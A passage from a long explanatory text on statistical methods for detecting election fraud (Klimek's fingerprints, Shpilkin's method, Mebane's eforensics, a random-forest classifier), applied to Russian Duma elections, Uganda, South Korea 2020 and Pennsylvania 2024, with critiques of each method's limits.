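Klimek and colleagues tried every combination of f_i and f_e from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and α from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1, more than half a million in all. For each combination, they compared the simulated and official numbers of units in which the winner received each percentage of the vote. They kept the combination with the smallest squared differences. Because the simulation involves chance, they repeated the search 100 times and averaged the results.

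| Election | Units with incremental fraud (f_i) | Units with extreme fraud (f_e) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia 2003 | 31% | 0.9% |
| Russia 2007 | 64% | 3.8% |
| Russia 2011 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia 2012 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0% |

The estimates for the other eight countries were also zero or close to zero. The 64% figure for 2011 means that the model fits best if 64% of units had at least some fraud, often a small amount. It is not the share of votes that were false. Extreme cases are easier to see directly. In 2011, roughly 3,000 Russian units with turnout close to 100% reported every vote for United Russia, the ruling party. Together, these units had more than two million registered voters.

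The results also hold for coarser data. When Klimek and colleagues merged the Russian units into about 85 regions, both estimates stayed clearly above zero. Simpler measures, such as how heavy the tails of the vote distribution are, changed greatly with unit size.

The model's main weakness is that it can explain departures from its baseline only as fraud. If support for the winner has a long upper tail for reasons other than fraud, the fit can improve only by raising f_i. The near-zero results in other countries show that this does not usually happen in honest elections, but eight of the nine comparison countries are European and the other is Canada. None combines Russia's size with its ethnic and regional variety.

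### Two clusters in Canada and a smear in Finland

Canada's fingerprint has two clusters, although nobody suspects massive fraud there. The winning Conservatives took 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and more than 40% in eight of the other twelve provinces and territories. Turnout was similar in both parts of the country, so one cluster lies above the other instead of up and to the right. The estimates of f_i and f_e were close to zero at every level of aggregation.

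Finland is harder to interpret because its cloud of points spreads in two directions. Klimek and colleagues attribute this to the True Finns, a party whose radical campaign mobilized voters fairly evenly across the country except around Helsinki, where the winning National Coalition Party did much better than elsewhere. A successful campaign can therefore link turnout to a party's results without any fraud. The points spread less toward high turnout than in Russia or Uganda, and the fraud estimates were near zero.

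They concede that such differences within a country can affect f_i but insist that these differences cannot explain extreme fraud. This seems right, because a lively campaign may bring out more supporters of one party but is very unlikely to produce thousands of units where everyone votes, and votes for the same party. The estimate of f_e is therefore the stronger evidence of fraud, though it covers only a few percent of the units.

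### Shpilkin's method

Sergey Shpilkin, a physicist who began analysing Russian elections in 2007, estimates the number of added votes rather than the number of stations with fraud. Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026) traces his approach to John Brady Kiesling, an American diplomat who first studied how candidates' vote shares changed with turnout.

The method assumes that in an honest election, each candidate's share of the vote does not change with turnout. A party that wins 35% at stations with low turnout should also win about 35% at stations with high turnout. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 22 million fake votes cast for Putin in presidential election* (2024) explains that if one plots each candidate's votes against turnout, honest curves should have the same shape and differ only in size.

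The analyst first chooses a reference group of stations that look honest, usually those where turnout is fairly low and the ruling party's share does not yet rise with it. Dividing the ruling party's votes in this group by everyone else's gives a ratio k. At other stations, the number of anomalous votes is

A = L − k × O,

where L is the ruling party's official vote and O the official vote for all others. The analyst adds up these differences across the country.

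Suppose the reference stations resemble the one in the earlier example, with 140 votes for the ruling party and 260 for the others. Then k is 140/260, or about 0.54. If someone stuffs 200 ballots for the ruling party at a similar station, it reports 340 votes for the ruling party and 260 for the others. The formula gives 340 − (140/260) × 260 = 200 anomalous votes, which is the number of ballots stuffed.

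If the staff transfer 100 votes instead, the station reports 240 and 160. The expected vote for the ruling party is only 86, because the formula treats the reduced opposition vote as genuine. The formula therefore gives about 154 anomalous votes, although the staff falsified 100.

If every station transfers 100 votes, the reference stations also report 240 and 160. The ratio k rises to 1.5, the expected vote for the ruling party is 240, and the formula gives zero anomalous votes. The formula misses fraud affecting a quarter of all votes cast because the reference stations contain the same fraud.

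The formula can also count anomalous votes at a single honest station, where there are none. If 400 people vote and split evenly between the ruling party and its opponents, the count is 92. If they split 80 to 320 against the ruling party, it is minus 92. The method depends heavily on the assumption that places with unusually strong support for the ruling party do not also have unusually high turnout. If that holds, these errors cancel out over thousands of stations.

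The method assumes that all falsification for United Russia came from ballot stuffing, which Shpilkin (2021) calls "not fully accurate" in *2021 State Duma elections*. He examined returns from 96,840 polling stations and located the centre of the dense core with a technique that limits the influence of outlying stations. Turnout there averaged 38%, and United Russia's share was between 31% and 33%, depending on the estimate.

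### The State Duma election of September 2026

Russians elected a new State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 18–20 September 2026. The final official turnout was 59.8% and United Russia won 349 of the 450 seats, according to Vedomosti's *Ни одна из думских партий не высказала претензий к результатам выборов* (2026). The party's official share of the party-list vote was about 58%, but analysts who applied Shpilkin's method to the returns estimated it at 34–35%.

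Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, published the lower estimate, 34%, and The Insider's *Novaya Gazeta Europe analysis shows Putin's party would have won only 34%* explains how it was reached. The 35% estimate appears in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* (2026), which Khairutdinov and Rina Nikolaeva wrote for the investigative outlet IStories, using data that the analyst Petr Zhizhin had compiled from the election commission's website. UNN's *System's Agony* (2026) reports Zhizhin's own estimate and one by Boris Ovchinnikov, co-founder of the research firm Data Insight. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) contains a fingerprint of the election.

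| Who calculated it | Returns used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novaya Gazeta Europe | Available returns, without Moscow and several regions | United Russia at about 34% |
| Zhizhin | Data from the commission's website | United Russia at about 35% |
| IStories | Zhizhin's data from 21 September, with 94% of the count entered; no Moscow or online votes | United Russia at no more than 35%; about 18.4 million of its 30 million paper votes in doubt |
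| Ovchinnikov | First 20,000 result sheets, from about 23% of stations; no Moscow | About 55% of United Russia's votes in doubt; real turnout below 40% |
| Meduza | 82,124 stations, about 85% of the total | Core of ordinary stations at about 35% |

The IStories figures are consistent with each other. Subtracting 18.4 million from 30 million leaves 11.6 million. If that is 35% of the genuine vote, the other parties had about 21.5 million votes, and 30 million is 58% of the official total. The ratio of 11.6 to 21.5 matches the 140 to 260 split in the worked example, so one can think of the reference group as thousands of such stations.

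The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent. IStories relied on Zhizhin's data, all the analysts started from the same official returns, and most used the same method. If that method is biased, all the estimates based on it will share the bias.

Comparing these analyses provides a partial check because they used different reference groups. IStories used stations with 20–29% turnout. Ovchinnikov found that votes for United Russia and the other parties rose together until turnout reached about 42%, above which stations with inflated turnout became noticeable. Meduza's core was in much the same place as in 2021, when turnout there was around 35–40%. If United Russia's share had already been rising steeply between 20% and 40% turnout, these choices should have produced different results.

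Ovchinnikov calls his figure of 55% provisional. According to the Bulgarian report *Руски анализатор видя 55% измама в гласовете за партията на Путин*, he warned that it covers only inflated turnout and assumes that all the false votes went to United Russia. Outlying stations, which are more loyal to the government, tend to report first, and he thinks this makes his estimate conservative. But it could also make the estimate too high, if officials in loyal areas stuff more ballots than those in the cities.

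### What the estimates leave out

None of these estimates covers the whole election. IStories left out Moscow, where about 80% of votes were electronic and the commission did not publish them by polling station. It also left out online votes in 32 other regions. Vedomosti reports that more than seven million people voted online across all 33 regions, and that United Russia officially received 50.79% of their votes. The 35% figure is therefore an estimate for paper voting outside Moscow, and it applies to the whole country only if the other voters had similar preferences.

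The IStories calculation also lacked complete returns from Bashkortostan, which has three million voters, from the Leningrad and Smolensk regions, and from the occupied parts of Ukraine other than Crimea, because the commission had not published them at the time. Novaya Gazeta Europe also excluded regions where it suspected that officials had credited United Russia with other parties' votes on a large scale, because the method cannot measure this properly.

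The gaps lasted well beyond election week. UNN's *У росії через тиждень після "виборів" так і не змогли опублікувати повні* (2026) reports that data on almost six million voters were still missing on the evening of 27 September. The commission's system did not show 84% of the data for the Kursk region. The commission had published district results for the occupied territories but no figures for individual stations. Roman Udot, a former co-chair of the election monitoring movement Golos, blamed the delay on contradictions in falsified figures. Fakti.bg's *Руската ЦИК обяви резултатите след безпрецедентно забавяне* (2026) notes that this is an analyst's assessment and not a court's finding.

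All the estimates in the table were made before the commission approved the final results, and nobody appears to have published a new one based on complete returns. More data would probably change the number of doubtful votes more than the 34–35% share, because the share depends on the stations in the core. Six million voters are about one in eighteen of the electorate.

Comparison with earlier elections suggests that stuffing has grown. Shpilkin (2016), in *Statistical estimates of vote counting fraud during Russian State Duma elections*, estimated that United Russia received 12.6 million fraudulent votes that year. For 2021, bne IntelliNews' *Statistical study shows half the votes in Duma election were probably fake* reports his estimate as about 14 million. The figure for 2026 is 18.4 million, even though it excludes Moscow and online voting.

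Official turnout rose from 48% in 2016 to 52% in 2021 and 60% in 2026, but estimates of real turnout changed much less. Euromaidan Press' *Statistical method measures voting fraud of Russia's pro-Putin party* (2016) gives Shpilkin's estimate for 2016 as 36.5%. His estimate for 2021 was 38%, and Ovchinnikov's for 2026 is below 40%. If these estimates are right, nearly all of the increase in official turnout came from ballots that were fabricated or not cast freely.

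### Volkov's objection and the shrunken core

In Meduza's fingerprint for 2021, most stations lay in a core where United Russia received about 30% of the vote, with a tail extending toward higher turnout and vote share. In 2026, the core was much smaller and thinner, and the tail had grown into a dense "body" with several clusters. United Russia's share in the core had risen only slightly, to about 35%.

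If the core stations are honest, support for United Russia rose by about five percentage points over five years that included the invasion of Ukraine. Meduza considers this reading reasonable, with qualifications. But officials may also have begun to falsify results at stations that still look ordinary, which would raise the party's share at the core stations without any change in public opinion.

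Leonid Volkov, who heads political projects at the Anti-Corruption Foundation, objects to the estimates for a related reason. He argues that Shpilkin's method works when there is a clear core of verifiably honest stations and relatively few dishonest ones, and that Russia in 2026 no longer meets these conditions. In 2011, he wrote that such methods showed millions of stolen votes and put United Russia's real result between 32% and 40%, but he did not vouch for any more precise figure.

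His objection is a good reason to distrust the difference between 34% and 35%, but a weaker reason to doubt that fraud was massive. Suppose IStories has the correct vote for the other parties but the wrong reference share. If United Russia's real share was 30%, because officials had already inflated the results in the core, there would be nearly 21 million false votes. If it was 40%, because the remaining honest stations were mostly in places where the party is unpopular, there would be nearly 16 million. The number would be zero only if the real share was the official 58%.

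This calculation does not help if officials also transferred votes on a large scale, because the other parties' vote counts would then be wrong too. There are signs that they did. The IStories analysis, as summarized in the Bulgarian article *Методика на изборни измами*, found that where turnout exceeded 82–83%, the other parties' votes fell as United Russia's rose. Stuffing alone would leave those votes unchanged.

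The 2024 presidential election is a better example of the problem Volkov describes, because Meduza found that its core of ordinary stations had disappeared. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported "at least 22 million" fake votes for Vladimir Putin, and two days later it published an estimate of 31.6 million in *Fake it till you make it* (2024). Both articles used Shpilkin's method on the same 74.5 million paper ballots. A gap of nearly ten million votes is not very surprising when there is no clear core to use as a reference.

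Opinion polls offer a weak outside comparison for 2026. Világgazdaság's *A Kreml várakozásait is felülmúlta Putyin pártja* (2026) cites polls from a week before the election that put United Russia at 37.4% and 33%, close to the core. However, if those percentages include undecided respondents, the party's share among actual voters would have been higher. Two exit polls gave it 49.4% and 52.8%, below the official result but much closer to it than to the forensic estimates.

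### Places where support and turnout rise together

The strongest innocent explanation for a comet's tail is that some places have both higher turnout and more support for the ruling party. A village with 1,000 registered voters, where 340 vote for the ruling party and 260 for others, has the same figures as the earlier station with 200 stuffed ballots, so those figures can't show which of the two had fraud.

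A candidate's vote share can also rise with turnout in honest elections. Shen (2018), in *Выборы и статистика*, a Russian-language review of the evidence, discusses tests that Myagkov, Ordeshook and Shakin ran on American counties where they considered significant fraud very unlikely. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, one candidate's support rose with turnout in a way that would have looked suspicious in Russia. Separating the precincts that George W. Bush won from those that John Kerry won weakened the pattern, presumably because the two groups had different kinds of residents.

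The same step did not remove the odd pattern in Hamilton County, Ohio, but the pattern was similar in four presidential elections from 1992 to 2004. If fraud had caused it, local Democrats would have had to overlook fraud against them for more than a decade. The researchers concluded that the precincts differed in some natural way not yet identified, though an analyst who had only the county's fingerprint might have reported fraud.

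In Moscow's 2009 city election, however, for every ten points more turnout a district had, the vote for the ruling party, United Russia, was almost ten points higher as a share of registered voters. The Communist vote barely changed. For the innocent explanation to hold, almost all the additional voters in high-turnout districts would have had to support United Russia.

Defenders of the results suggested that opposition supporters always vote, whereas United Russia has many passive supporters who vote only when reminded. Shen objects that reminders reach everyone, so this explanation also requires the other parties to have almost no passive supporters. One commentator recalled that in St Petersburg in 1997, polling stations that sold cheap vodka and sandwiches had three times the turnout of those that sold tea and buns. This could explain the pattern only if the vodka attracted United Russia's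 voters and had no effect on Communist voters.

Vladimir Churov, then head of the election commission, and his co-authors argued instead that turnout differs between town and country. This is a sensible point about turnout itself, but it cannot explain the pattern in a chart they also published for urban stations alone. In that chart, votes for the winner, Dmitry Medvedev, rose with turnout, while votes for his rivals stayed flat or fell slightly.

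A better way to allow for geography is to compare each station with others nearby. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner, 2023) measures turnout and vote shares relative to the average in the same constituency. It then compares small stations with large ones, because officials can intimidate voters more easily where there are few witnesses. Small stations showed higher turnout and more support for President Erdoğan, but the difference was only just outside the range found in 21 trusted elections.

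Their separate test for stuffing, based on the ordinary fingerprint, found it in an estimated 2.4% of units in the first round and 1.9% in the second. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero. Remote areas with one or two ballot boxes had clusters with high turnout and lopsided results, some favoring Erdoğan and others his opponent. The government had no reason to stuff ballots for the opponent, so some of this probably reflects places where people vote together.

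Comparisons over time are more informative, because the residents of a district change slowly. Shen cites figures for Nizhny Novgorod compiled by Alexander Kireev. In the 2007 Duma election, turnout was 49–53% in all nine areas of the city, and United Russia won 50–59% of the vote. By 2011, turnout had fallen slightly in five areas, and the party's share there had dropped by 22–26 percentage points. In the other four, turnout had risen by 4–20 points and the party's share had dropped by only 4–14.

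In the Kanavinsky district, for example, turnout rose from 50% to 69% between 2007 and 2011, while United Russia's share fell from 55% to 51%. In Sormovsky, turnout fell from 52% to 46% and the party's share fell from 57% to 30%. If permanent differences between residents had caused the 2011 gap between the districts, it should also have been visible in 2007.

Ballot scanners make it harder to falsify counts, but they should hardly affect turnout, since voters see them only when they arrive. In Stavropol in 2011, stations with scanners reported 45% turnout and 34% for United Russia, compared with 61% and 55% at stations without them. The gap was largely new, since the party's result had fallen by 29% on average from 2007 at stations with scanners and by only 7% elsewhere. This counts against the explanation that the authorities might have installed scanners in opposition neighbourhoods.

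St Petersburg came closest to an ideal test in 2011, because voters there elected the Duma and the city's assembly on the same day from the same list of parties. United Russia's average result was nearly the same in both contests, at 35.4% for the Duma and 37.0% for the assembly. Yet at station 1445, it received 262 of 1,193 votes for the Duma and 1,576 of 1,688 for the assembly. At 58 stations its Duma vote exceeded its assembly vote by more than 300, and at 47 the reverse was true. For technical reasons, a station could be under different higher commissions for the two votes.

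Differences in wealth, ethnicity or enthusiasm cannot explain this, because the same people were voting in the same building. The comparison shows that at least some high-turnout, high-share results in Russia were false, but not what proportion of the tail was false nationwide. Some remote districts probably do support the government more strongly than the core does, and to that extent Shpilkin's method overstates the number of false votes.

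Világgazdaság reports a similar contrast in 2026 between two polling stations in one Moscow school. At the station with observers, United Russia's candidate received 90 votes, the Communist 125 and the Green candidate 102. At the other, where a journalist said that staff had refused to admit an observer, they received 675, 24 and 8. Journalists picked this pair because the contrast was so striking, so it cannot show how common such differences were. However, differences between the two stations' residents are unlikely to explain it.

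## Models that estimate the number of fraudulent votes

Judging whether fraud was large enough to change the winner requires an estimate of the number of false votes, which a test that only flags an election as suspicious does not provide. Shpilkin's method estimates a national total, and Klimek's model estimates the share of polling stations with fraud. Walter Mebane's eforensics model, which builds on Klimek's, estimates whether there was fraud at each polling station and, if so, how many votes were false.

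The model divides fraudulent votes into two kinds. "Manufactured" votes are cast for the leading candidate in the name of people who abstained. "Stolen" votes are votes for other candidates that officials counted for the leader. A manufactured vote widens the leader's margin by one and a stolen vote widens it by two, so 100,000 fraudulent votes could account for a lead of 100,000 to 200,000.

### How eforensics works

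*Developments in Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds* (Ferrari, McAlister and Mebane, 2018) describes the model in detail. It needs three numbers from each station: eligible voters, votes cast and votes for the leader. In the model, each station belongs to one of three classes (no fraud, incremental fraud or extreme fraud), called latent classes because the returns do not record which one applies.

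Let τ be the true turnout at a station and ν the leader's true share of the vote. If there was fraud, m is the fraction of abstainers whose votes someone manufactured, and s is the fraction of opposition votes that someone stole. As shares of all eligible voters, the reported abstentions a and the leader's reported votes w are then

a = (1 − τ)(1 − m)

w = τν + m(1 − τ) + sτ(1 − ν).

At a polling station without fraud, m and s are both zero. With incremental fraud they are small or moderate, and with extreme fraud they are close to 1.

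At the earlier station with 1,000 registered voters, 140 people vote for the ruling party, 260 vote for others and 600 stay at home. If officials manufacture votes for a third of the abstainers and steal a tenth of the opposition votes, the ruling party gains 200 manufactured votes and 26 stolen ones. The station then reports 366 votes for the ruling party, 234 for the others and 400 abstentions.

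Nobody could calculate the amount of fraud from these figures alone, because an honest station with 60% turnout and 61% support for the ruling party would report the same numbers. There are two equations and four unknowns, so the model also has to use data from other stations. It assumes that true turnout and true support follow a common pattern across the country, apart from differences that the researcher allows for, such as a separate average for each county.

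| Quantity | What determines it in the returns |
|---|---|
| True turnout and true support for the leader | The bulk of stations, after allowing for county or other known differences |
| Share of stations in each class | How many stations fit the main pattern, how many depart from it moderately in the leader's favour, and how many report nearly full turnout and nearly unanimous support |
| Manufactured votes | Fewer abstentions than expected, with extra votes for the leader |
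| Stolen votes | Fewer opposition votes than expected, with extra votes for the leader |

The estimates of fraud therefore depend on what the model treats as normal variation. One version treats each voter's decision as the toss of a weighted coin. Results at real polling stations differ by much more than chance alone would produce, and county averages remove only some of the difference. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that this version cannot account for the extra variation, which is partly why they also developed one based on normal distributions. If a model allows too little normal variation, it can fit a precinct with unusually enthusiastic voters only by classifying it as fraudulent.

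The estimation is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability distribution for each unknown (a prior) and revises it using the returns. The calculation is too complicated to do exactly, so a computer uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves step by step through possible combinations of values and spends more time on those that fit the data and the priors well. The estimate is the average number of fraudulent votes across the thousands of combinations the computer records. The spread of the vote counts across those combinations gives a credible interval, the range that contains the true number with a stated probability if the model is correct.

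The version based on normal distributions uses a prior in which every division of stations among the three classes is equally likely. Under this prior, the expected share of stations with fraud is two-thirds. Returns from thousands of clear-cut stations would outweigh the prior, but it is not adjusted for countries where fraud is rare.

Earlier versions of the model always estimated a probability of fraud above zero. Ferrari and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it could drop a fraud class if the data did not require it. This removes small estimates of fraud that come from the mathematics alone, but it doesn't help if honest voters produce a pattern that looks like fraud. The model also assumes that only one party benefits from fraud, so it cannot represent an election in which both sides cheat.

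### Uganda, Ohio and the courts

Mebane's *Election Forensics* (2024), a talk to journalists, includes estimates for two presidential elections in Uganda and for the 2004 presidential election in Ohio. All three estimates allow for differences between regions, using provinces, districts or counties.

| | Uganda 2006 | Uganda 2011 | Ohio 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling stations or precincts | 19,750 | 23,827 | 11,364 |
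| With incremental fraud | 4,092 | 3,921 | 1,924 |
| With extreme fraud | 533 | 447 | 5 |
| Manufactured votes | 174,000 | 225,000 | 79,000 |
| Stolen votes | 188,000 | 87,000 | 98,000 |
| Fraudulent votes as a share of the leader's total | 8.8% | 5.7% | 6.4% |

Extreme fraud is much more common in the Ugandan results, as one would expect, but the estimated overall share of false votes is higher in Ohio than in Uganda in 2011. Taken literally, the Ohio figures also mean that George W. Bush lost the state, because removing the fraudulent votes from his total and returning the stolen ones to his opponents would put them about 150,000 votes ahead. Either fraud this large decided the American presidency, or the model classifies many honest votes as fraudulent.

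Mebane defends the model mainly by arguing that its estimates agree with court findings. In France, the Constitutional Council annulled the results in eight of 577 districts after the 2017 parliamentary election. He found that annulment was more likely in districts with more estimated fraud relative to the winner's margin. He estimates that the chance of annulment rises from about 0.3% in a district with no estimated fraud to about 11% where the estimated fraud equals the margin. He found a similar link with the 716 ballot boxes whose results a Mexican court annulled in 2006.

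These results support the model less strongly than they appear to, because both calculations divide the estimated fraud by the margin of victory. A close contest gets a high value even if the model estimates little fraud, and courts have more reason to annul a close result because a small irregularity could have changed it. Close margins could therefore explain some of the link between high values and annulments even if the model detected no wrongdoing.

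The Ugandan comparison avoids this problem by using the number of estimated fraudulent votes on its own. Courts confirmed 355 cases of malpractice at polling stations in 2006. The predicted chance that a court upheld an allegation about a station rose from about 1.6% with no estimated fraudulent votes to about 2.4% with 100. The model's estimates therefore carry some information about real malpractice, but a fairly small amount. This link also cannot show that the totals are right, because a model that doubled every estimate would rank the stations in the same order.

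### Training a classifier on simulated fraud

In *Election Forensics: Using Machine Learning and Synthetic Data for Possible Election Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Alvarez and Levin (2019) train a computer program on artificial elections in which they know what fraud occurred, instead of fitting one equation for fraud to the official returns. Mebane's talk lists this method alongside his own as a way to estimate fraud.

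The researcher simulates honest returns, then alters some of them, for example by adding ballots for one party or moving votes between parties, and labels each polling station as clean or manipulated. A program called a random forest then learns to predict the labels. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts stations by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether turnout exceeds 80%. The program gives each station the label that most of the trees assign to it. Once trained, it can classify stations in a real election, where the labels are unknown.

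This approach can use combinations of clues that would be difficult to put into a formula. But the program learns to detect only the kinds of fraud that the researcher simulated. If every manipulated station in the training data has stuffed ballots, the program will learn to treat high turnout as a warning sign. It may then classify a real station as clean if the staff moved half the opposition's votes to the ruling party without changing turnout. It could still score almost perfectly on further simulated elections, because those contain the same kind of stuffing.

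The simulated honest elections matter as much as the simulated fraudulent ones. If they include no town where a popular mayor gets everyone out to vote, the program may mistake such a town's high turnout for fraud. Training on real polling stations where someone observed fraud would avoid invented examples, but the program would then learn only from fraud that was caught.

### Strategic voting and mobilisation

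Honest voting can produce exactly the same returns as either kind of fraud in the model. Suppose that at the station with 1,000 voters, 26 supporters of a small party decide their party cannot win and vote for the ruling party instead. The ruling party gains 26 votes, the opposition loses 26 and turnout stays the same, just as if 26 votes had been stolen. Likewise, if a campaign persuades 200 people who would have abstained to vote for the ruling party, the returns are the same as if 200 votes had been manufactured.

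A better algorithm cannot distinguish fraud from strategic voting or strong campaigning when both explanations imply the same numbers. Information about voters could help if it showed where such voting or campaigning was likely. Subtracting county averages helps account for differences between counties, but not for a campaign that concentrates on particular neighbourhoods, and it can also hide fraud that affects a whole county.

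This confusion is expected in theory because the model searches for separate clusters of stations, on the assumption that fraud creates them. Ferrari and colleagues explain that such clusters can form whenever voters imitate one another or otherwise come to behave alike. Strategic voting has this effect too, since many people react to the same news about who can win.

German elections provide a good test because strategic voting is common there and voters can file formal complaints about how officials run the election. Mebane, Klaver and Miller (2016), in *Frauds, strategies and complaints in Germany*, classified complaints about federal elections from 1949 to 2009. For 2005 and 2009, they checked whether such a model's "fraud" parameters were related to the complaints, to measures of strategic voting, or both.

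The model's parameters were linked to both complaints and strategic voting. The link with complaints suggests that the parameters pick up some real problems, although a complaint is only an allegation and may be unrelated to fraudulent votes. The link with strategic voting means that a positive estimate of "fraud" can reflect ordinary tactical decisions. These findings come from Mebane's own research, so they are hard to dismiss as a hostile critic's view.

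Voter mobilisation might cause a similar problem, as an example from Ohio shows. Mebane's talk compares precincts within 16 miles of a megachurch with those farther away. The model found fraud in 12% of the closer precincts and 18% of the others. When he left out precincts near mostly African American ones, it found fraud in 22% of the closer precincts and 18% of the others. If churches encouraged their members to vote, and most of those members favoured Bush, the second result could occur without anyone tampering with a ballot.

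According to the National Press Foundation's *Eforensics Researcher Explains Procedural vs. Realized Fraud* (2024), Mebane told journalists to ask whether a method can separate fraud from strategic behaviour and from "lost votes", meaning votes never cast because of voter suppression or lack of interest. He concedes in the same talk that eforensics does not deal with either directly. Overall, he considers its estimates "valid but imperfect".

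### South Korea 2020

Soon after South Korea's parliamentary election on 15 April 2020, Mebane published a working paper estimating that a significant share of the winning party's votes may have been "fraudulent". Politicians and online commentators cited it to support their claim that the election was rigged. According to Votebeat's *A warning from Korea*, the country's Supreme Court investigated and found no evidence of misconduct.

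Mebane had warned that "frauds" in the model's sense might or might not result from bad actions, and that statistics alone were not definitive evidence. But news coverage presented the technical term as an accusation. The Korean words that people used for his findings strongly imply deliberate wrongdoing, according to Inbok Rhee, a political scientist at Yonsei University.

Mebane's data also appeared to lack about 100,000 votes and one whole constituency. He got the data from an anonymous person with an encrypted email address, whom he called a "secret person". Korean politicians and academics said he had misunderstood how the country reports results. He had not checked his understanding with election officials, and explained that he does not speak Korean.

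Rhee and other political scientists later tested the effects of such claims in a study modelled on the controversy and published in 2024. They told Korean voters about a hypothetical claim by a prominent foreign academic that fraud was substantially likely. Although the claim was not definitive, it increased belief in fraud, lowered confidence in the election and raised support for an investigation.

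More than 30,000 people signed a petition for a full recount. Election authorities decided to count ballots by hand in the 2024 election, partly to address the doubts. Mebane later removed the paper from his website because it contained errors that he did not want to spend time fixing. The site has no notice of the removal, according to Votebeat. Copies still circulate online.

### Pennsylvania 2024

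Donald Trump won Pennsylvania in 2024 by 120,266 votes. In April 2025, the Election Truth Alliance, a new nonprofit that had already published its own analysis of the results, asked Mebane to examine them. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Expert on voter fraud finds evidence of serious fraud in Pennsylvania presidential* (2025) includes the group's summary of his working paper.

The main estimate was 225,440 possibly fraudulent votes across 9,157 precincts, nearly twice Trump's margin. The summary attributes 111,088 of these to "malevolent manipulation" with high confidence, and the rest to a mixture of manipulation and strategic voting. A version that allowed more for differences between counties gave 210,392 possibly fraudulent votes, of which 88,600 were malevolent. The most conservative version put the malevolent votes at 25,374. Even if all of those were stolen, they would account for less than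 half of Trump's margin.

The narrow credible interval for the main estimate, 207,757 to 252,978, covers only uncertainty about the model's parameters. It leaves out the far more important possibility that the model attributes the pattern to the wrong cause. The estimate amounts to 6.4% of Trump's votes, the same proportion as for Bush in Ohio 20 years earlier. Two elections are too few to prove anything, but similar results from such different contests would be expected if the model counts a certain amount of ordinary American voting as fraud.

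*His model was built to detect voter fraud*, an investigation by Walker and Huseman for the news organization Votebeat, reports a direct test of Mebane's model. Michael Alvarez, one of the researchers behind the random-forest method, and the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Marc Meredith simulated fraud-free returns and ran the model on them. It estimated about as much fraud as Mebane had reported in his Pennsylvania paper.

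Mebane replied that this was "no surprise", because an election simulated without fraud may still contain the effects of high mobilisation or strategic behaviour. That may well be true, but if the model produces a similar estimate when there is no fraud, its estimate for Pennsylvania is not evidence of fraud. He also said he prefers to test the model against real elections, such as those in France and Mexico. Those comparisons are useful, but they cannot replace a simulation, because nobody knows the true number of fraudulent votes in a real election.

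Meredith offered a simpler explanation for the pattern. Registered Republicans turned out at higher rates than registered Democrats in nearly every Pennsylvania county. Precincts with many Republicans would therefore tend to have both high turnout and strong support for Trump, the combination the model classifies as fraud. He worries that the model classifies votes as fraudulent because doing so improves its fit to the data.

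Mebane mentions this possibility on the seventh page of his paper, where he writes that Pennsylvania was the target of intense campaigning and that "maybe most or almost all" of the incremental manufactured votes are false positives. He later wrote to his critics that the model alone cannot separate fraud from strategic behaviour when the two occur together. These statements are hard to reconcile with an estimate of 111,088 malevolent votes made "with high confidence".

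The argument is partly about the word "fraud". Mebane defines it as malevolent distortion of voters' intentions that changes or could change the outcome, but he also says his labels do not imply intentional wrongdoing. When Walker and Huseman asked why he did not call the findings anomalies, he answered, "Because it measures frauds." Alvarez objected that nobody else uses the word that way. The South Korean experience suggests that readers will take the word in its usual sense, whatever the paper's definition.

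Mebane also relied on data from the Election Truth Alliance without checking it with officials or knowing that Pennsylvania published the same figures. After Votebeat pointed out that he had misinterpreted some of the data, he revised his list of precincts with extreme fraud. His first version identified Philadelphia and Huntingdon as counties with high levels of malevolent distortion. A revised version from July 2026 replaced Huntingdon with Bradford without explaining the change.

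Mebane says his critics have not seen his whole argument, parts of which he is keeping for a book, and this makes his case hard to assess. No peer-reviewed journal has published the eforensics model, and the *American Political Science Review* rejected an early version in 2020. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *More on election fraud claims in Pennsylvania*, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, read both the Pennsylvania paper and an earlier description of the method and could not understand either. He also doubted anyone would be reading them without Mebane's name on them.

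Votebeat consulted ten experts about the paper and the model, and all of them doubted that the model can accurately detect fraud in American elections. Kirill Kalinin, a former student of Mebane's who has worked with him on election forensics, was more sympathetic and called the Pennsylvania paper balanced. He said such methods work well on autocracies, but he was less sure about democracies. This distinction is reasonable if fraud is more common in autocracies.

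The Election Truth Alliance presented Mebane's findings as corroboration of its own. But one of the methods it used in Pennsylvania, Shpilkin's, responds to the same combination of high turnout and strong support for the winner as Mebane's model does, so the agreement adds little evidence.

In November 2025, the group sued Pennsylvania's chief election official and three counties, demanding a hand count of the paper ballots. It relied on Mebane's findings for its claims about Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Federal judge Susan Paradise Baxter dismissed the case on 12 June 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *Challenge to 2024 Pa. elections rejected; No relief for 2026* (2026), she ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue, because none had identified a ballot of their own that was miscounted. Statistics about whole precincts or counties could not show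 that any particular voter had been harmed.

The ruling therefore did not decide whether the model was right. *The Path Forward*, a commentary by greenneighbour that is sympathetic to the plaintiffs, explains that the judge closed the claims about 2024 for good but allowed the group to try again with claims about future elections. The group filed a new complaint in August 2026, which mentioned neither Mebane nor his analysis.

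greenneighbour objects that the group cannot get the evidence the court wants without the investigation that it is asking for. In its own summary of Mebane's work, the group concedes that actual proof can come only from comparing paper ballots with the electronic results. Officials in Pennsylvania had already done some of this in 2024, through risk-limiting audits (hand checks of randomly drawn paper ballots) and smaller spot checks. Mebane's paper does not address the fact that they had audited the results.

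## Checking official returns against observers, tally sheets and paper ballots

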